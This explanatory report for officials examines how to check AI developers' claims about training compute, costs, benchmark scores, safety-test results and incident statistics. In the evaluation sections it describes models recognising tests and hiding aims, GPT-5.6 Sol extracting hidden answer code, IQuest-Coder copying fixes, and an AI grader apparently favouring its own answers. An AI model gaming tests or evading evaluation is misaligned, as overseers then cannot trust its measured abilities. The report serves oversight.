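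The two calculations can't confirm the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and count its parameters, but the token count and the chip-hours come from DeepSeek alone. A company that wanted to hide half of its compute could halve both numbers, and the results of the two calculations would still match.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The same technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, and many readers took this for the cost of developing DeepSeek-V3. Commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. On 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's apparently low costs, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

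DeepSeek explained that it calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, which cover pre-training and the shorter stages after it, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The result, about $5.6 million, estimates what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. At $3 an hour, the estimate would be $8.4 million. DeepSeek also wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It didn't include salaries or hardware purchases either.

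Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster DeepSeek used would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. That is eleven times the published figure, though the owner could use the chips for other models afterwards. The final training run may also be only a small part of a project's spending, as it was for IBM's Granite 3 8B.

The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of repeating DeepSeek's finished recipe on rented machines, but it is too low for a ministry planning a national model, which would also have to pay for failed attempts.

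### Models whose makers disclose nothing

Governance bodies can't apply either formula directly to the leading models of 2026, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameters, tokens or chip-hours behind them. Erben and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025. They found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods and of how it divided its compute.

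Officials and journalists therefore rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. Where possible, Epoch uses the same two formulas and fills the gaps with news reports, executives' remarks and known details of a company's data centres. When those are missing too, it can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is the least reliable, because a company that found a more efficient way to train would appear to have used more compute than it did.

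Epoch marks the records in its model database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The labels stand for 90% ranges of about three, ten and thirty times in either direction. Next to the Commission's 30% margin, these ranges show how far from the 10²⁵ threshold a figure must be before it settles which side a model is on:

| Figure | Margin | Below the threshold if under | Above the threshold if over |
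|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, under EU guidelines | 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch, "confident" | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch, "likely" | 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Epoch, "speculative" | 30 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even the narrowest range Epoch uses would run from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, so the estimate alone couldn't prove that GPT-4 was over the threshold. For a model estimated at 5 × 10²⁶, even a speculative estimate would be enough to show that it was over. Outside estimates therefore work well for the very largest models, but they are poor checks near the threshold, where a company has the most to gain from reporting a low figure.

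Jaime Sevilla, a founder of Epoch, is also one of four authors on the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

### Where the world's AI computing is

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 "largest-known" AI clusters, and China 15%. These figures very probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 systems, mostly from public information, and found the same shares. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

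The panel's executive summary omits the word "known", which appears in the main text, and refers to "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". A minister who reads only the summary would mistake the dataset for a complete ranking.

If the dataset covers 15% of world capacity, and American systems make up 75% of the capacity in it, those systems account for about 11% of the world total. The dataset doesn't show where the other 85% is, so the true American share could mathematically be anywhere from 11% to 96%. The realistic range is much narrower, because American companies buy a large share of the leading AI chips and US export rules restrict sales to China. The United States almost certainly has the most AI computing, but the 75% figure covers only systems that researchers could find, and clusters that their owners keep secret, in China or elsewhere, are the most likely to be missing.

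### Records from the machines themselves

Better evidence would come from the data centre. Erben and colleagues note that companies renting out computing power might be able to confirm how much a developer used without seeing its model or data. An electricity meter can also help. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours would take about 3,700 megawatt-hours. If the meter showed 10,000 megawatt-hours over the same weeks, an inspector would know that something else had been running and could ask what it was.

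More ambitious methods exist mainly on paper. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how rival states could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six kinds of check:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some features common; easy to get around without further research |
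| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Suitable devices still to be designed or identified |
| Physical sensors | Power readings show the total work done, and trusted machines rerun part of the training | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared or misreported training | Ready to use |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents |
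| Intelligence agencies | States gather their own evidence | Already in use for other purposes |

Any such system must confirm that a declared training run was as large as the developer claimed, and find runs that the developer didn't declare. A perfect log from one data centre can confirm the size of a declared run but can't be used to detect a second run in another building. An EU regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector, since it can fine a company and usually doesn't face a state determined to deceive it, so it could make good use of methods that Baker and colleagues consider too easy to evade.

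Whistleblowing is the furthest along. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has already launched a tool for it. Its value depends on how many people inside the company know the true figure and whether any of them will disclose it.

Meanwhile, the AI Office can ask developers for total and active parameters, tokens at each stage of training, chip type and hours, measured utilisation, number format, and the computing used for synthetic data. With these inputs, one analyst can run both calculations in an afternoon. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

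## Checking evaluation scores

Outsiders can check an evaluation score more directly than an energy or compute figure, because anyone with access to a model can run a public test on it. But two careful testers often get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). If a developer's score is higher than an outsider's, the cause may be chance, a different setup, a different version of the model, or selection. An official should rule out chance and differences in setup before alleging selection.

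### Choices that move a score

The wording of the prompt is the most obvious choice, though it often matters little with recent models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) while testing an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

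The scaffold matters far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface testers use to access the model can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points on one agent test between its own interface and a standard one.

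Tools and token budgets limit what a model can do during a test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, models taking that mathematics test can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. But on a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

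Testers sometimes leave out problems. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical trouble. If a model solves 334 of those 477, its score is 70%. On the full set it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary analysis, human graders gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 72.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 62.0%. Sol marked the other four leading models about 10 points lower than the humans did, but marked itself only 4 points lower, which put Sol ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like bias towards its own answers, although differences between the models' answers could also explain it.

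A developer chooses which version of the model to test. One product name can cover an early prototype, a version tuned for a particular test and the version customers get.

### Chance and repeated attempts

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so every score has a margin of error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

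If a model scores 80% on 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so its score on an endless supply of similar questions probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving that margin requires four times as many questions. When two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 200 questions, the margin on the difference between them is nearly 8 points, so a three-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. If both models take the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question, which usually gives a narrower margin.

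Repeating a test reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions the benchmark happens to include. A developer that reports a very small margin of error after many runs on 200 questions has probably counted only the variation in answers.

The number of attempts can change a score much more than chance does. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing four times is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds therefore raises the expected score from 40% to 87%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A model that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest would still score 40%.

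Whether the best of four attempts is a fair measure depends on the use. An attacker can try four ways into a computer system and will know which one worked, but a patient who gets four different answers to a medical question has no similar way to tell which is right.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which built and runs the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% two days later.

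OpenAI had explained in December that o3 scored 25% when using a great deal of computing per problem. Its chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. After the release, an OpenAI researcher added that the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use, so its results could differ from the earlier ones. Epoch AI said the gap might come from a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computing, or a different set of problems (180 in December, 290 in April).

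Chance can't account for the gap, since the margins of error are about 6 points for OpenAI's result and 3.5 for Epoch AI's. The change of problems probably doesn't fully explain it either. A 25% score on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the larger set of 290 included those 180, a model that could solve the same 45 would score at least 15% on it. Computing power, scaffold and model version must explain much of the difference, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed. OpenAI probably did get 25%, but with a system that the public could not use.

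OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and that Epoch AI hadn't explained the relationship clearly enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private. A model trained on the solutions would probably have scored well above 10%, so the released o3's score gives no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a verbal promise is weak protection, and readers of the December announcement didn't know they were relying on one.

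Neither of the two o3 scores is comparable with a current one, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 after an audit found errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar, and that Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set. Some of the difference between 10% and 87% therefore comes from changes to the test.

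### Meta's Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, the mid-sized model. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* notes that this put Maverick second overall.

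But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version came 32nd, according to the news site Skila AI. Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental" chat version in small print, and the company said it tries many custom variants.

Other testers also failed to reproduce Meta's results. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed this to differences between cloud services. That is plausible for some tests, because Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models sometimes return errors or cut answers short, which lowers the score. It can't explain the leaderboard result, because the two versions were different models.

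In January 2026 Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times more bluntly that the Llama team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was leaving to start his own company. He didn't run the Llama team and had fallen out with Meta's leadership, so his account isn't neutral, but it fits what happened on LMArena.

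*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem went beyond one model. LMArena had let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

To see how much a company could gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was due to chance, since each score had a margin of about 20 points. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

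Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so how much Meta gained from them is unknown. Their simulation gives inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, so an official shouldn't quote either. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that one company's decision to submit more models doesn't make the contest unfair to the rest. That doesn't answer the statistical objection that the best of many scores will usually be too high, no matter who is allowed to choose it.

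### How far developers' scores differ from independent ones

On a simple question-and-answer test, developers' scores usually hold up. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with those of leading developers:

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
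| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and the average gap is about 1.1 points. The margin of error on that average is roughly 2 points, so the true gap could be zero. The comparison covers only the best model Epoch AI had tested from each developer, so it leaves out some larger gaps. For example, Anthropic claimed 65% on the same benchmark for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperature.

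The choice of tests can matter more than the accuracy of any single score. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

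CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so there is no sign that DeepSeek inflated it. CAISI's assessment differed from DeepSeek's mainly because it included tests that DeepSeek's report didn't. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored within about three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 32% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on a test of moving software between programming languages, compared with 78%.

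CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects well against choosing benchmarks to suit the results. The eight-month figure still deserves some caution because CAISI belongs to one of the two governments whose industries it was comparing, outsiders can't run its unpublished software test, and it estimated the 32% from only part of the cybersecurity tasks.

Independent scores can also be too low. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many models' scores jumped in February 2026 because Epoch AI had improved its setup, not because the models had changed. An official who had compared a developer's score with Epoch AI's older one might have wrongly accused the developer of exaggerating.

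Sometimes an outside test supports a dramatic claim. Willison (2026) points out that AISI's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview backed up what Anthropic had said about the model's skill at finding security flaws.

Launch reports often compare a new model with its rivals, and these comparisons should be checked separately. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developer had copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports, so the comparison mixed different setups. Only eight developers reran the rival models under a single setup, and only eight reports included a third-party evaluation. Türkoğlu used AI models to read the reports, but their readings agreed well on these items.

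### Safety tests reverse the incentive

High scores help a developer sell a coding assistant, but a high score on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. The developer then has a reason to prefer a low score, and can get one without falsifying anything. It can test with a small token budget, a basic scaffold and a single attempt, or leave the model's safeguards on so that it refuses the questions.

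A high score on such a test shows that the model has the ability, but a model that scores low may still have it and need a different setup to show it. AISI therefore treats a score that was still rising when the token budget ran out as a lower bound. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, leading models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that to about 14 hours.

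In another AISI study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%. This took money but no special skill from the operator, so a safety test with a small budget can badly underestimate what a criminal could do. But weak elicitation can be done in good faith. AISI capped its own earlier tests at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold to make the models easier to compare, and it admits that this understates what they can do.

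A test's answer format can hide an increase in risk. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test, which suggested no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that OpenAI asked for one correct option per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its harder version, which requires every correct option. o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, so the easier format had probably reached its ceiling. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report appeared.

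Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

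An official can look for this kind of bias by comparing a company's marketing with its safety report. Fixing software bugs and finding ways to exploit them draw on many of the same skills, so if the company gave its model ten million tokens per task for the advertised coding score but one million for the hacking test, it should explain why.

### Models that recognise a test

Stronger elicitation doesn't help much if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July 2026 that leading systems are getting better at recognising test environments and producing misleading evaluation results. This is hard to solve because, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a model that hides a dangerous aim during a test leaves the same record of answers as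 a model that doesn't have one. They recommend examining the model's internal workings as well, but concede that the methods aren't yet mature. They still consider ordinary tests sufficient to show that an ability is present.

A related problem is cheating, in which a model scores points without doing the task. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The testers had accidentally left the later history of each software project in the test environment, and the model copied the fixes from it.

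METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

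| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An official who cites that conclusion as independent evidence should record that it rests partly on figures from the developer.

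METR also noticed the model reasoning about the test environment. LayerLens, which sells evaluation services, reports in *The Score on the Box* that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The newer model could be recognising tests less often, or recognising them just as often and mentioning it less, and a count of such remarks can't show which.

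### What a usable report contains

The most detailed checklist for safety scores is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, and most would suit other kinds of test. A report that an official can use should give:

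- the danger or ability the test is about, an example question, and the score that would count as worrying or reassuring;
- the number of questions, any that the developer left out, the answer format, and any departure from the benchmark's standard method;
- who or what graded the answers, and how well the grader agreed with others;
- the exact version of the model, whether it is the one on sale, and which safeguards were on;
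- the prompts, scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts;
- the average score, the number of runs and the margin of error;
- the score of human experts, or another comparison that gives the number a meaning;
- what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

An official should add to these a list of the other versions and tests the developer tried but didn't publish. STREAM doesn't require this list.

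Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. On the same basis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None of the three gave full details of elicitation, a sample question, or the conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

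These grades measure reporting, so a test's grade may not match how well it was run. The graders also helped write the standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. But the graders chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so most others from that period were probably worse.

Some evidence suggests that practice has since improved. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, credits an Anthropic report with describing its tools, agent setup and use of "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in some tests and OpenAI for strong external testing.

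A published model card may not show how each score was produced. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template doesn't specify how to link each score to its benchmark, prompt and scoring settings. An official may therefore find a table of scores and a separate, general description of methods, with no way to tell which method produced which score.

Some evaluation details, such as questions about making a weapon, could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. Developers rarely need to withhold the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results across a range of budgets instead of one, which would let an official see whether a reassuring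 score had levelled off or was still rising when the test stopped.

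## Checking incident counts and usage statistics

Incident counts, unlike evaluation scores, describe what happened once people were using a model. Suppose a company logs 1,000 cases of misuse one year and 2,000 the next. Misuse may have doubled, but the company may also have widened its definition of misuse, installed a better detector, gained twice as many users, or started to log each complaint about the same case separately. To tell these explanations apart, an official needs to know how the company defined misuse, how much effort it put into detecting it, how many users it had, and how it counted duplicate complaints.

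A change in reporting rules can greatly increase an incident count. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to a clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes this twelvefold rise to a 2024 law that made reporting child sex trafficking compulsory. Trafficking may also have grown, but no one can tell from these counts.

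Checking for duplicates is just as important. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos that year, but fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times.

### A million reports from Amazon

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

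Amazon filed 380,000 of the reports to NCMEC marked "Generative AI", and by its account none of them concerned AI-generated images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, explained that Amazon had been scanning data gathered to train its models and reporting possible matches with known abuse images. Companies ticked the same checkbox on NCMEC's form for AI-generated images, users' prompts and photographs found in training data, so the total mixed very different events.

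NCMEC also complained that it couldn't act on Amazon's reports, because they gave almost no information about where the images came from. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, a digital fingerprint used to recognise copies. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero reports" from Amazon's AI division in 2025 were actionable. Amazon replied that, because of how it sourced the data, it didn't have the details an actionable report needs. It added that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives.

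In an April 2026 letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) put its 2025 total at 1,098,047 reports. Its staff had since reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. The scanner's error rate per file may still have been low. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of them. But real abuse images were so rare in the data that even this small error rate produced about 250 false reports for every confirmed one.

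The corrected figure also comes from Amazon, which did the review itself and hasn't described how its reviewers decided. Amazon has given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, so NCMEC can check some of those images. The original reports lacked the files, so NCMEC can't use them to check the million that Amazon withdrew. There is no particular sign that the review was wrong, but an official who cites the 99.6% should record that Amazon calculated it.

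The retraction also makes Amazon's trend almost meaningless. All of its businesses filed a total of 64,195 reports in 2024. The 2025 total is either 1,120,171 as filed, a seventeenfold rise, or 26,500 after the retraction, a 59% fall. The 2024 total may contain false positives too. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people at Amazon now confirm each detection from the public web before reporting it. So Amazon's 2026 count will probably be far below the million it first filed for 2025, even if the web contains just as much abuse material.

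Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". That now looks too strong. For all of 2025, NCMEC counted over 1.5 million AI-related reports, about 400,000 of them from sources other than Amazon's AI division. In March NCMEC published a breakdown of these:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, without Amazon's AI division |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
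| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell how | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and prompts | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse images found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, so some 70,000 reports are missing from the breakdown. A legislator who asks how many reports of AI-generated abuse images there were in 2025 could be told 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million, all from NCMEC. The 7,000 covers people who made or had such images. The 182,000, which NCMEC uses in its annual report, also includes people who altered existing files or tried to generate new ones. The 1.5 million is not a count of reports of AI-generated abuse images.

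### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first official figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* worked out how many people the percentages implied:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People implied | Share of messages |
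|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so they shouldn't be added together. The two suicide percentages also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

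OpenAI explained its method only in outline. Working with clinicians, it wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and used them to identify conversations. It called the results an initial analysis, warned that they might "change materially", and said it tolerates some false positives to catch more real cases. It didn't publish how many conversations it analysed, which week or weeks they came from, or how often its system was wrong.

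The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they include people who were already ill and mentioned it in a chat. They also can't be converted into a yearly rate. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure is also 0.07% of users. If different people do so each week, it could be as high as 3.6%.

An incident rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose two chatbots each have ten million weekly users and 1,000 incidents. If people send five messages a week to one and fifty to the other, the rate per user is the same but the rate per message differs tenfold. OpenAI didn't define an "active" user either. If it counts accounts, one person with two accounts counts as two users, and a family that shares one account counts as one.

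Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, called the release a small step in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures, which would show whether anything had improved, and asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. Platformer hoped for new data within six months to a year. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of over 900 million weekly users but no new rates.

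In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's earlier warning that companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. She points to the subtitle of OpenAI's post, where the company advertised a 65–80% cut in responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI didn't say how common such responses had been in real conversations. If 10% of responses to people in distress fell short before, a 65% cut leaves 3.5%, but if 40% did, it leaves 14%.

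### Correcting for detection errors

An automated detector makes two kinds of error, and anyone who knows how often it makes each can correct the count. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines real cases with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

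Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI has published neither error rate, so the ones below are purely illustrative. They show what an observed 0.15%, its figure for suicidal planning or intent, could mean:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True rate | People, of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | Any | 0 | 0 |
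| 99.9% | 80% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |

The first row shows that a detector with 99.85% specificity could produce the whole 0.15% from false alarms, although a true rate of zero isn't believable among 800 million people. For the 0.07% with signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with 99.93% specificity could do the same. OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for such errors, but it doesn't say so.

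An official should also ask whether the error rates apply to messages or to users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000, so its specificity per message is 99.999%. A person who sends 100 messages a week then has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week, so the specificity per user is about 99.9%. If people sent more messages, the observed share of users flagged would rise even if nobody's mental health had changed.

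Specificity this close to 100% is hard to measure directly, so it is easier to start from the cases the detector flagged:

true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. It would be about one in three in the table's second row, and it was 0.4% for Amazon's scanner. Clinicians can estimate it by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Sensitivity takes more work to estimate, because someone has to look for the cases the detector missed. If the true rate is 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users contains only about 15 real cases. OpenAI discusses precision and sensitivity (which it calls "recall") in a footnote to its post, so it has probably estimated both and could supply them to a regulator.

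No formula can remove disagreement about what counts as a real case. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. Judging from a few lines of text whether a user is in crisis is a different task, but it may be no easier.

### When other researchers reuse the rates

OpenAI's percentages have since appeared in medical research, without the warnings. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of the 215,712 people receiving mental health care there. They wrote that this rate "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

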